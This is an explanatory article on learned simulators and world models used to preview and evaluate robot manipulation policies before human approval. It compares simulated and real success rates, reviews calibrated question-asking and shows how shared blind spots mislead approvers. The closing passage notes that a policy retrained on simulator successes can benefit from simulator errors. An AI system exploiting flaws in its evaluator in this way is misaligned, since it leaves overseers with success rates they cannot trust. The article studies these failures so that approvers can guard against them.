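Predictions also seem to help more with some parts of a task than others. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials on a real robot with a model that could use its predicted images and a version that could not. The version that could not use them had a larger share of its failures while looking for an object or approaching it, while the other model's failures more often involved contact.

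Zhu and colleagues then disturbed different parts of the prediction. Errors in the more distant frames did the most harm before contact, while grasping and placing depended more on the nearest frames. The researchers suggest that distant predictions may be less reliable or less relevant once the robot touches something. A predicted video may therefore show an approver which cup the arm will approach more reliably than whether the grasp will work.

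Software can also check a prediction during the run. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) notes that models whose predicted images guide their actions usually stop using the prediction once they have generated the actions. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) instead uses a small network to compare the prediction with new camera images. The network also takes the planned actions and the instruction as input, and it triggers a new plan if the old one no longer looks reliable.

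If a person were approving the plan, the software could stop the robot at that point and show them the new video. The accepted video would then limit what the robot may do during the run, much as a keep-in zone does for the Mars rover. The check might not detect a stalled robot if its prediction also shows no movement, but a robot standing still is less dangerous than one that leaves its approved path.

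### Liking an explanation and being able to rely on it

A model can also describe its prediction in words. *AWM-VLA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that predicts a compact numerical description of the future scene and each object in it, without generating a video. Software turns the strongest predicted change into a short sentence, such as "cup moves onto plate". The paper reports that human raters preferred these explanations in 83.1% of cases.

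Only five raters scored the explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lanji and colleagues converted the scores into the share of cases in which raters preferred an explanation to a baseline, but do not say how many explanations each person rated or whether the raters saw what the robot did next.

Someone may prefer "cup moves onto plate" because it is short and mentions the right objects, but it is accurate only if the cup ends up on the plate. AWM-VLA succeeded in 58.9% of its simulated kitchen tasks, so if its sentence always described a completed task, the sentence would be false in about 41% of runs. Raters who saw only the text could like it just as much in those runs.

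Lanji and colleagues also report a faithfulness score of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a similar model that predicts the scene as a whole. They do not explain how they calculated the score. In research on explanations, faithfulness normally means that an explanation reflects what influenced the model's decision. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be inaccurate, because a policy may act on a wrong prediction that its grip will hold.

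Lanji and colleagues could measure accuracy by recording each sentence before the robot moves, comparing it with the result, and reporting failed runs separately. A policy that predicted "cup falls over" before knocking over a cup would be more useful to an approver than one that always predicted success. Lanji and colleagues recommend checking plans before deployment and treating the model's predictions as advisory when the stakes are high.

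## Running a policy inside a learned simulator before approving it

To see a whole task in advance, engineers can have a policy control a virtual robot inside a world model. The policy chooses the actions, and the world model generates the camera images that should follow. (NEO instead derives its actions from the video.) Unlike a conventional digital twin, a world model can start from a few photographs.

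An approver could watch one simulated run as a preview of the robot's next attempt, or count the successes in hundreds of runs to decide whether to release the policy. Most of the published evidence is about the second use.

### How the policy and the simulator take turns

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, describe a simulator of this kind for a robot arm with two fixed cameras and a third on its wrist. A simulated run has five steps:

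1. An engineer supplies one real image from each camera, the arm's joint angles and an instruction, such as "fold the towel".
2. The policy outputs an action chunk, which covers up to a second of motion.
3. A small network works out the joint angles that these actions would produce, and the software converts them into gripper positions.
4. The world model takes the gripper positions, the current images and seven earlier frames, and generates the next second of video for all three cameras.
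5. The policy receives the last generated images as if the cameras had taken them, and the loop returns to step 2.

Write $\hat o_t$ for the images at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction, $\pi$ for the policy, $W$ for the world model and $H$ for the length of a chunk. Each round is then

$$A_t \sim \pi(\hat o_t, \ell), \qquad \hat o_{t+H} \sim W(\hat o_t, A_t)$$

Only the first set of images is real.

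Guo and colleagues trained the world model on DROID, a public collection of about 95,600 recordings of one type of robot arm in 564 scenes. About 19,000 of the recordings show failed attempts, which matters because a simulator trained only on successes may not depict failures accurately.

Guo and colleagues found little variety between runs, even though the policies draw new noise in every round. Given the same starting images and instruction, a policy tended to grasp the same object each time. To get different behaviour, the researchers had to reword the instruction or move the virtual arm to a new starting position.

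### How errors build up with length

Long simulated runs drift because the world model continues from frames it generated itself, which is also why LingBot-VA's uncorrected predictions drift. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboWorld* that the model usually continues from real frames during training.

They measured the drift on a small set of videos of a robot pushing objects, using a score for how different two images look to people (0 means identical). A model trained in the usual way scored 0.055 within its training horizon and 0.106 beyond it. Their method, which trains the model partly on its own slightly flawed frames, scored 0.053 and 0.077, so it reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

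Ctrl-World limits drift with a memory of earlier frames and the arm's position in each, so when the arm returns to a place, the world model can retrieve how the table looked there. In 256 ten-second tests, a typical pixel was off by roughly 7% of the brightness range for the fixed cameras and 11% for the wrist camera. Without the memory, the errors were slightly larger. Without the link between each frame and its gripper position, the wrist camera's error rose to about 16%.

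Pixel errors don't show whether the cup is in the right place. Suppose the virtual cup shifts by 2 mm in each one-second round of an eight-second trip. It ends up 16 mm from where it should be if the shifts all go the same way, and typically about 6 mm away if their directions are random. The policy acts on the generated images, so it follows the virtual cup and may still grasp it. If it does, the simulated run succeeds, and the real one might too, even though in the first case their paths end 16 mm apart. That gap doesn't matter to an approver who only counts successes, but it could badly mislead one who wants to check for 20 mm of clearance around the glass.

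Mistakes about contact are worse. If one generated frame wrongly shows the cup between the robot's fingers, the following frames show the arm lifting it, so the simulation shows a missed grasp as a success.

### Whether simulated success rates match real ones

Guo and colleagues tested three publicly available policies on seven tasks, including folding a towel, closing a laptop and putting an object in a drawer. They ran each policy on a real arm and in the simulator from the same starting images, and people judged every run. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 runs for each combination. Averaged over the seven tasks, the results were:

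| Policy | Right action attempted, real | Right action attempted, simulated | Task completed, real | Task completed, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 37% | 25% | 34% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 52% | 42% | 48% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 82% | 69% | 76% | 49% |

The simulator put the policies in the right order, although a random ranking of three policies would do that one time in six. It also underestimated completion rates in all 21 combinations of policy and task. It did worst on the laptop, which the policies closed in 15%, 50% and 70% of real runs but in 0%, 0% and 5% of simulated ones. Guo and colleagues blame the simulator's poor handling of collisions, sliding and rotation. In real runs, the policies also tend to try again after a failed grasp, which the simulator sometimes doesn't reproduce.

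Researchers usually summarise such comparisons with the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when the simulated rates plotted against the real ones fall exactly on a rising straight line. A simulator that halved every success rate would therefore have a correlation of 1. The completion averages above have a correlation of more than 0.999, even though the simulated rates are 15 to 27 points too low. An approver who required a 70% success rate would have rejected π0.5 because its simulated rate was 49%. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends these simulators for ranking policies and acknowledges that predicted and real rates do not always match.

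The strongest comparison of simulated and real results from 2026 is in RoboWorld. Jeon and colleagues took eight policies from RoboArena, a public ranking based on tests on real robots, and ran each one in their simulator from the same starting images as the real tests. The simulated results had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ranking. The 4,186 runs, each 30 seconds long, took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or about a minute and a half per run.

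A language model scored each simulated run's progress from 0 to 5. It used the wrist camera to spot simulator errors, such as an object vanishing, and gave the policy credit for what it had achieved before the error. This makes the ranking fairer, but the score no longer predicts how the run would end on a real table. The correlation also rose with the number of runs, as expected if many of the simulator's errors are random and cancel out.

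1X tested the evaluation model for its own robots on fewer tasks. The model takes a few real frames and a list of actions, generates four seconds of video and estimates whether the attempt will succeed. In the main comparison, the robot had to pick up objects and drop them into a station. 1X ran versions of several policies for ten minutes each on a real robot, and the operators did not know which version was running. Versions that scored much higher in the simulator usually did better on the real robot, but the gap between versions was often a different size. 1X shows these results in graphs and does not give a correlation coefficient.

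Some simulators make policies look better than they are:

- In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two simulators both made tasks look easier than they were. The test covered three policies on three tasks, with 5 real and 11 simulated runs for each combination.
- *PlayWorld* (2026) compared 20 real runs of each policy with 50 simulated ones. The correlation was 0.88, and the paper shows how invented successes can push the predicted rates away from the real ones.
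- *DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary world models invent successes after failed grasps, mostly for policies that rarely succeed. According to its fitted line, such a model would give a policy with a true success rate of 10% a rate of about 18%. The paper's own training method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator.

These overestimates are more dangerous for an approver than Ctrl-World's underestimates, because they can lead the approver to release a bad policy rather than delay a good one. The direction of the error varies between simulators, so no standard correction can fix it.

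Training the simulator on more examples of failure seems to help. 1X found that without them, its simulator moved objects to places where they were easier to grasp. Failures from the robot's own autonomous runs were the most useful, while failures that a person staged by remote control didn't help. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrain Ctrl-World on real runs of the policy they want to improve, including the failed ones. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for real failures by altering successful actions, such as by changing when the gripper closes. They reward the model for videos that follow the altered actions and look physically plausible. Because there is no real video of those failures to compare with, the model could still be rewarded for a plausible but wrong prediction.

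### Why a good match says little about the next run

1X claims that a simulator can identify the better of two policies 90% of the time if it judges 70% of single attempts correctly and the policies' real success rates differ by 15 points. A short calculation shows how this could work.

Suppose that the simulator is wrong about 30% of successes and 30% of failures. A policy with a real success rate $p$ then gets a simulated rate of

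$$0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4\,p$$

A simulator that wrongly predicts the outcome of about three in ten runs can still show which of two policies is better. Two policies with real success rates of 60% and 45% would score 54% and 48% in simulation. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 6, but the better policy still scores higher. If the errors are independent, about 230 simulated runs of each policy would be enough to identify the better one 90% of the time. With 1,000 runs each, the simulator would almost never get the order wrong.

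*WorldLine* (2026) measured how accurately five simulators predicted whether individual runs succeeded. Each simulator received a recorded sequence of actions, so it didn't have to predict what the policy would do. A vision-language model then judged whether the generated video showed success. The best simulator was right 74% of the time and the worst 71%, though some of the errors may come from the judge.

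Suppose now that a policy fetches the cup in 80% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, a perfect match. Suppose also that the simulated run and the real one agree 74% of the time. In 100 attempts, the results would be:

| | Real run succeeds | Real run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated run succeeds | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Simulated run fails | 13 | 7 | 20 |

If the approver sees the simulated arm fetch the cup, the chance that the real arm will do so rises from 80% to 84%. An approver who refuses every attempt that fails in the simulator stops 7 of the 20 real failures, but also 13 attempts that would have worked. Always predicting success would be right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the simulator.

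The table counts only outcomes, so a simulated run and its real counterpart can both count as successes even if the simulated arm passes the glass on the right and the real one on the left. An 80% success rate from hundreds of simulated runs is useful to someone deciding whether to release the policy, provided that they have checked it against real runs. But a person sitting beside the glass can't use it to predict the arm's route.

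### Drawing ten futures and asking when unsure

If the robot executes the same actions that the simulator tested, the policy does not sample new ones between the prediction and the run. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a method that works this way, called Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering. The paper tests it on two real-world tasks, putting a cup in a "clean" or "dirty" bin and fitting a block into a left or right hole, and on one simulated task, putting a nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. In each task, half of the training demonstrations showed one option and half showed the other.

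At each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing, the software goes through these steps:

1. The policy and a world model take turns, as in Ctrl-World, until they reach the end of the stage. The software does this for ten random draws.
2. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the cup is in the left bin".
3. The software merges sentences that mean the same thing, picks one motion at random from each group, and adds the option "none of these".
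4. A language model estimates how likely each option is to be what the user asked for.
5. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.

If one motion is left, the robot performs it. If several options are left, the robot asks the user which one they meant, rewrites the instruction and tries again. If only "none of these" is left, the robot asks a person to steer it by hand. Yuan and colleagues use these corrections to train a small network that adjusts the policy's actions.

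As with NEO, the robot does not correct the chosen motion while carrying it out, so if the real cup has slipped, the later actions no longer suit the scene.

**Setting the threshold.** Language models are often too confident, so a fixed rule such as "act above 90%" would not be reliable. Yuan and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. They collected 80 combinations of a scene and an instruction. Half of the instructions were clear ("place the cup in the left bin") and half ambiguous ("just put the cup away"). For every stage of each case, a person marked all the options that fitted the instruction. The case then received the score

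$$\kappa = 1 - \min_i \min_{y \in Y_i} P(y \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the situation at stage $i$, $Y_i$ is the set of correct options there, and $P$ is the language model's probability. The score is high if the model gave a low probability to any correct option at any stage.

The software was meant to keep all the correct options at least 85% of the time. With 80 cases, the cutoff is the 69th-lowest score, because $81 \times 0.85 = 68.85$, which rounds up to 69. If a new request resembles the 80 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 81 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the cutoff is at least 69/81, or 85.2%.

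If the 69th-lowest score is 0.6, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 40%. For "put the cup in a bin", the model might give 47% to the left bin and 45% to the right one, so the robot asks. For "put it with the dirty cups", the model might give the right bin 92%, so the robot acts.

The guarantee is an average over requests like those in the calibration set. It concerns whether the sentences match the request, and assumes the sentences are true. Yuan and colleagues say they assumed the world model's predictions always come true. If the model predicts a cup in the right bin and the real cup falls on the floor, the 85% guarantee doesn't cover that failure.

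If the language model is too confident, the threshold has to be so low that the robot asks about everything. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might mean, give each meaning a probability, and judge the options separately for each meaning. Suppose a user says "the hole on my dominant-hand side" and all ten samples go into the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model would probably answer "right" with high confidence. The separate steps bring in the possibility that the user is left-handed, which raises the probability of "none of these".

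### How well it worked and how often it asked

The main baselines were the policy alone and Forewarn, an earlier method that also predicts outcomes and has a language model choose one, but without calibration. Two more methods collected corrections by hand: HG-DAgger, which was also PHIL's main rival, and EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree. The success rates for the cup, with 20 trials per entry, were:

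| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| EnsembleDAgger, after learning | 40% | 50% |
| HG-DAgger, after learning | 50% | 55% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% |
| Calibrated, with questions, after learning | 90% | 80% |

With clear instructions, most of the gain comes from predicting outcomes and choosing among them, since Forewarn already reaches 80%. Calibration helps more when the instruction is ambiguous, but the difference between 50% and 65% is only three trials out of 20, which could easily be chance. On the simulated nut task, the full method reached 70% with clear instructions and 65% with ambiguous ones. Yuan and colleagues think the world model struggled to simulate the precise contact in that task.

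The rate of wrong actions matters more to an approver than the success rate. With ambiguous instructions, Forewarn acted and failed in 40% of trials, and the calibrated method in 10%. After learning, the calibrated method's rate rose to 20%. The robot had rightly asked for help in a quarter of the 20 trials before learning, but afterward it never asked. It succeeded more often, but it also acted and failed in two trials where asking would have avoided the failure.

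People had to steer the robot for 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for EnsembleDAgger. For the block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, and for the simulated nut about 6%, 20% and 27%. These rates count a question as one step, although reading and answering it takes longer than a step of motion, so a robot that asked constantly would still have a low rate. Yuan and colleagues use only charts to show the share of cases in which the robot asked a question, but half of the test instructions were deliberately ambiguous and should have prompted one. A variant that had the language model reason step by step asked in nearly all cases.

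### Choosing without asking anyone

*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) selects a robot's actions without human approval. Its software draws five action chunks from π0 and adds eight fixed movements, such as "up", "left" and "close the gripper". A world model predicts what the cameras would see after each of the 13 candidates, and a vision-language model scores how much progress each prediction shows towards the instruction. The robot starts the highest-scoring candidate, and the software chooses again after five control steps, about a third of a second.

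The robot had to put four unfamiliar objects into a container, with 20 trials per object:

| Method | Success over 80 trials |
|---|---|
| π0 alone | 23.75% |
| Best of several π0 chunks | 42.5% |
| Fixed movements only, best one chosen | 0% |
| π0 chunks and fixed movements, random choice | 0% |
| π0 chunks and fixed movements, best one chosen | 66.25% |

Choosing a candidate at random fails every time, so the gain depends on the ranking, not just on having more candidates. In a separate test with several objects on the table, the robot went for the right one in 56% of trials, up from 39%.

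The ranking is far from perfect. Cui and colleagues scored both predicted clips and real recordings of the same actions and found a correlation of 0.66, so the scores for predicted clips account for less than half of the variation in the scores for real recordings. The world model's error also grew with the length of the prediction. The robot may do so well anyway because it predicts only a short way ahead and chooses again every third of a second, so it can soon correct a poor choice.

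Each choice takes about 13 seconds to compute, so an eight-second trip to the cup, which needs 24 choices, would take more than five minutes of computation. Cui and colleagues say that running the candidates in parallel could make this much faster.

### What the person gains and loses when software filters the futures

Judging ten motions at the pace of Rosen and colleagues' headset users would take two minutes. Yuan and colleagues' robot instead asks one short question about something only the user knows. The user doesn't have to spot a collision in a video, which people often fail to do.

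But the filter also removes information that an approver might want. If one of the ten motions passes close to the approver's hands and another stays well clear, but both end with "the cup is in the right bin", the software merges them and picks one at random, so the approver never learns that they differed.

Merging samples also hides how likely each outcome is. If two samples put the cup in the bin and eight drop it, the user may see only the good outcome. A user who knew this might prefer to move the cup by hand. The software could easily show the count, though more than half the time, ten samples would still miss a mode that comes up in 5% of draws. Even without a world model, the software could also calculate how close each motion brings the arm to the person, because the actions determine the arm's path.

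DreamSteer doesn't show the person a preview. It also can't reject all 13 candidates, so it executes the highest-scoring one even if they are all bad. Cui and colleagues list this as one of its two causes of failure. The other is that different outcomes can look alike from a single camera, which leads the scoring model to score the wrong one higher.

Filtering for the best predicted outcome also tends to select the simulator's mistakes. For example, if three of ten sampled motions would work, and the simulator correctly passes 80% of good motions and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones, then on average 2.4 good motions and 1.4 bad ones pass. If the software picks at random from these, its choice will be bad about a third of the time, compared with 70% without a filter. But the video shown to the approver will always show a success, even when the motion would fail.

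### When the simulator and the policy share a blind spot

That calculation assumes that the simulator's errors are independent of the policy's, but they may well be related, because the two are often trained on the same data. Ctrl-World and RoboWorld both learned from DROID, as did the policies that Guo and colleagues tested in Ctrl-World. Yuan and colleagues trained their world model for the real tasks on the same 100 demonstrations as the policy, plus 250 of the policy's runs.

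Suppose the tall glass is transparent and the recordings contain hardly any transparent objects. The policy may then steer through the glass, and the simulator may show the arm passing through it without damage. All ten samples would succeed. Drawing 50 more wouldn't reveal the problem, and their agreement would look like strong evidence of safety.

For example, suppose a policy hits the glass in 10% of runs and the simulator misses 20% of collisions. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the policy's, 2 runs in 100 end in a collision that the simulator did not predict. But if half of the policy's collisions involve transparent glasses, and the simulator misses all of those and 20% of the rest, the number rises to 6 in 100. Engineers who had checked the simulator only with opaque glasses would still believe that it misses 20% of collisions.

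Something outside the camera's view can cause the same problem. In an example from 1X, the real robot had a mug to grasp but the simulator had no information about it, so the virtual hand followed the right path and closed on nothing. A policy given the same images would also have had no information about the mug.

Cui and colleagues argue that an object new to the policy may still be familiar to the simulator, because a policy usually learns from successful demonstrations, whereas a world model can also learn from failures, aimless play and videos of human hands. They trained their world model on several robot datasets and on recordings of people's hands, and its success with objects that π0 handled badly supports the argument. But the world model and the version of π0 they used were both trained on DROID, so the two are not fully independent.

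Retraining the simulator on the policy's own runs, as in *VLAW*, can help it predict failures it had missed, if those runs include such failures. Retraining may also make the simulator less reliable for other policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

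A policy trained in the simulator can learn to exploit such flaws. Guo and colleagues generated 400 runs per task in Ctrl-World, kept the 25 to 50 that succeeded and retrained π0.5 on them. Its success rate on unfamiliar instructions and objects rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. However, the retained runs could include some that succeeded only because of simulator errors. In that case, the retrained policy would also benefit from those errors if an approver tested it in Ctrl-World. A fairer test would use a real arm, or a simulator trained on other data, and would include objects that neither training set contains, such as the transparent glass.
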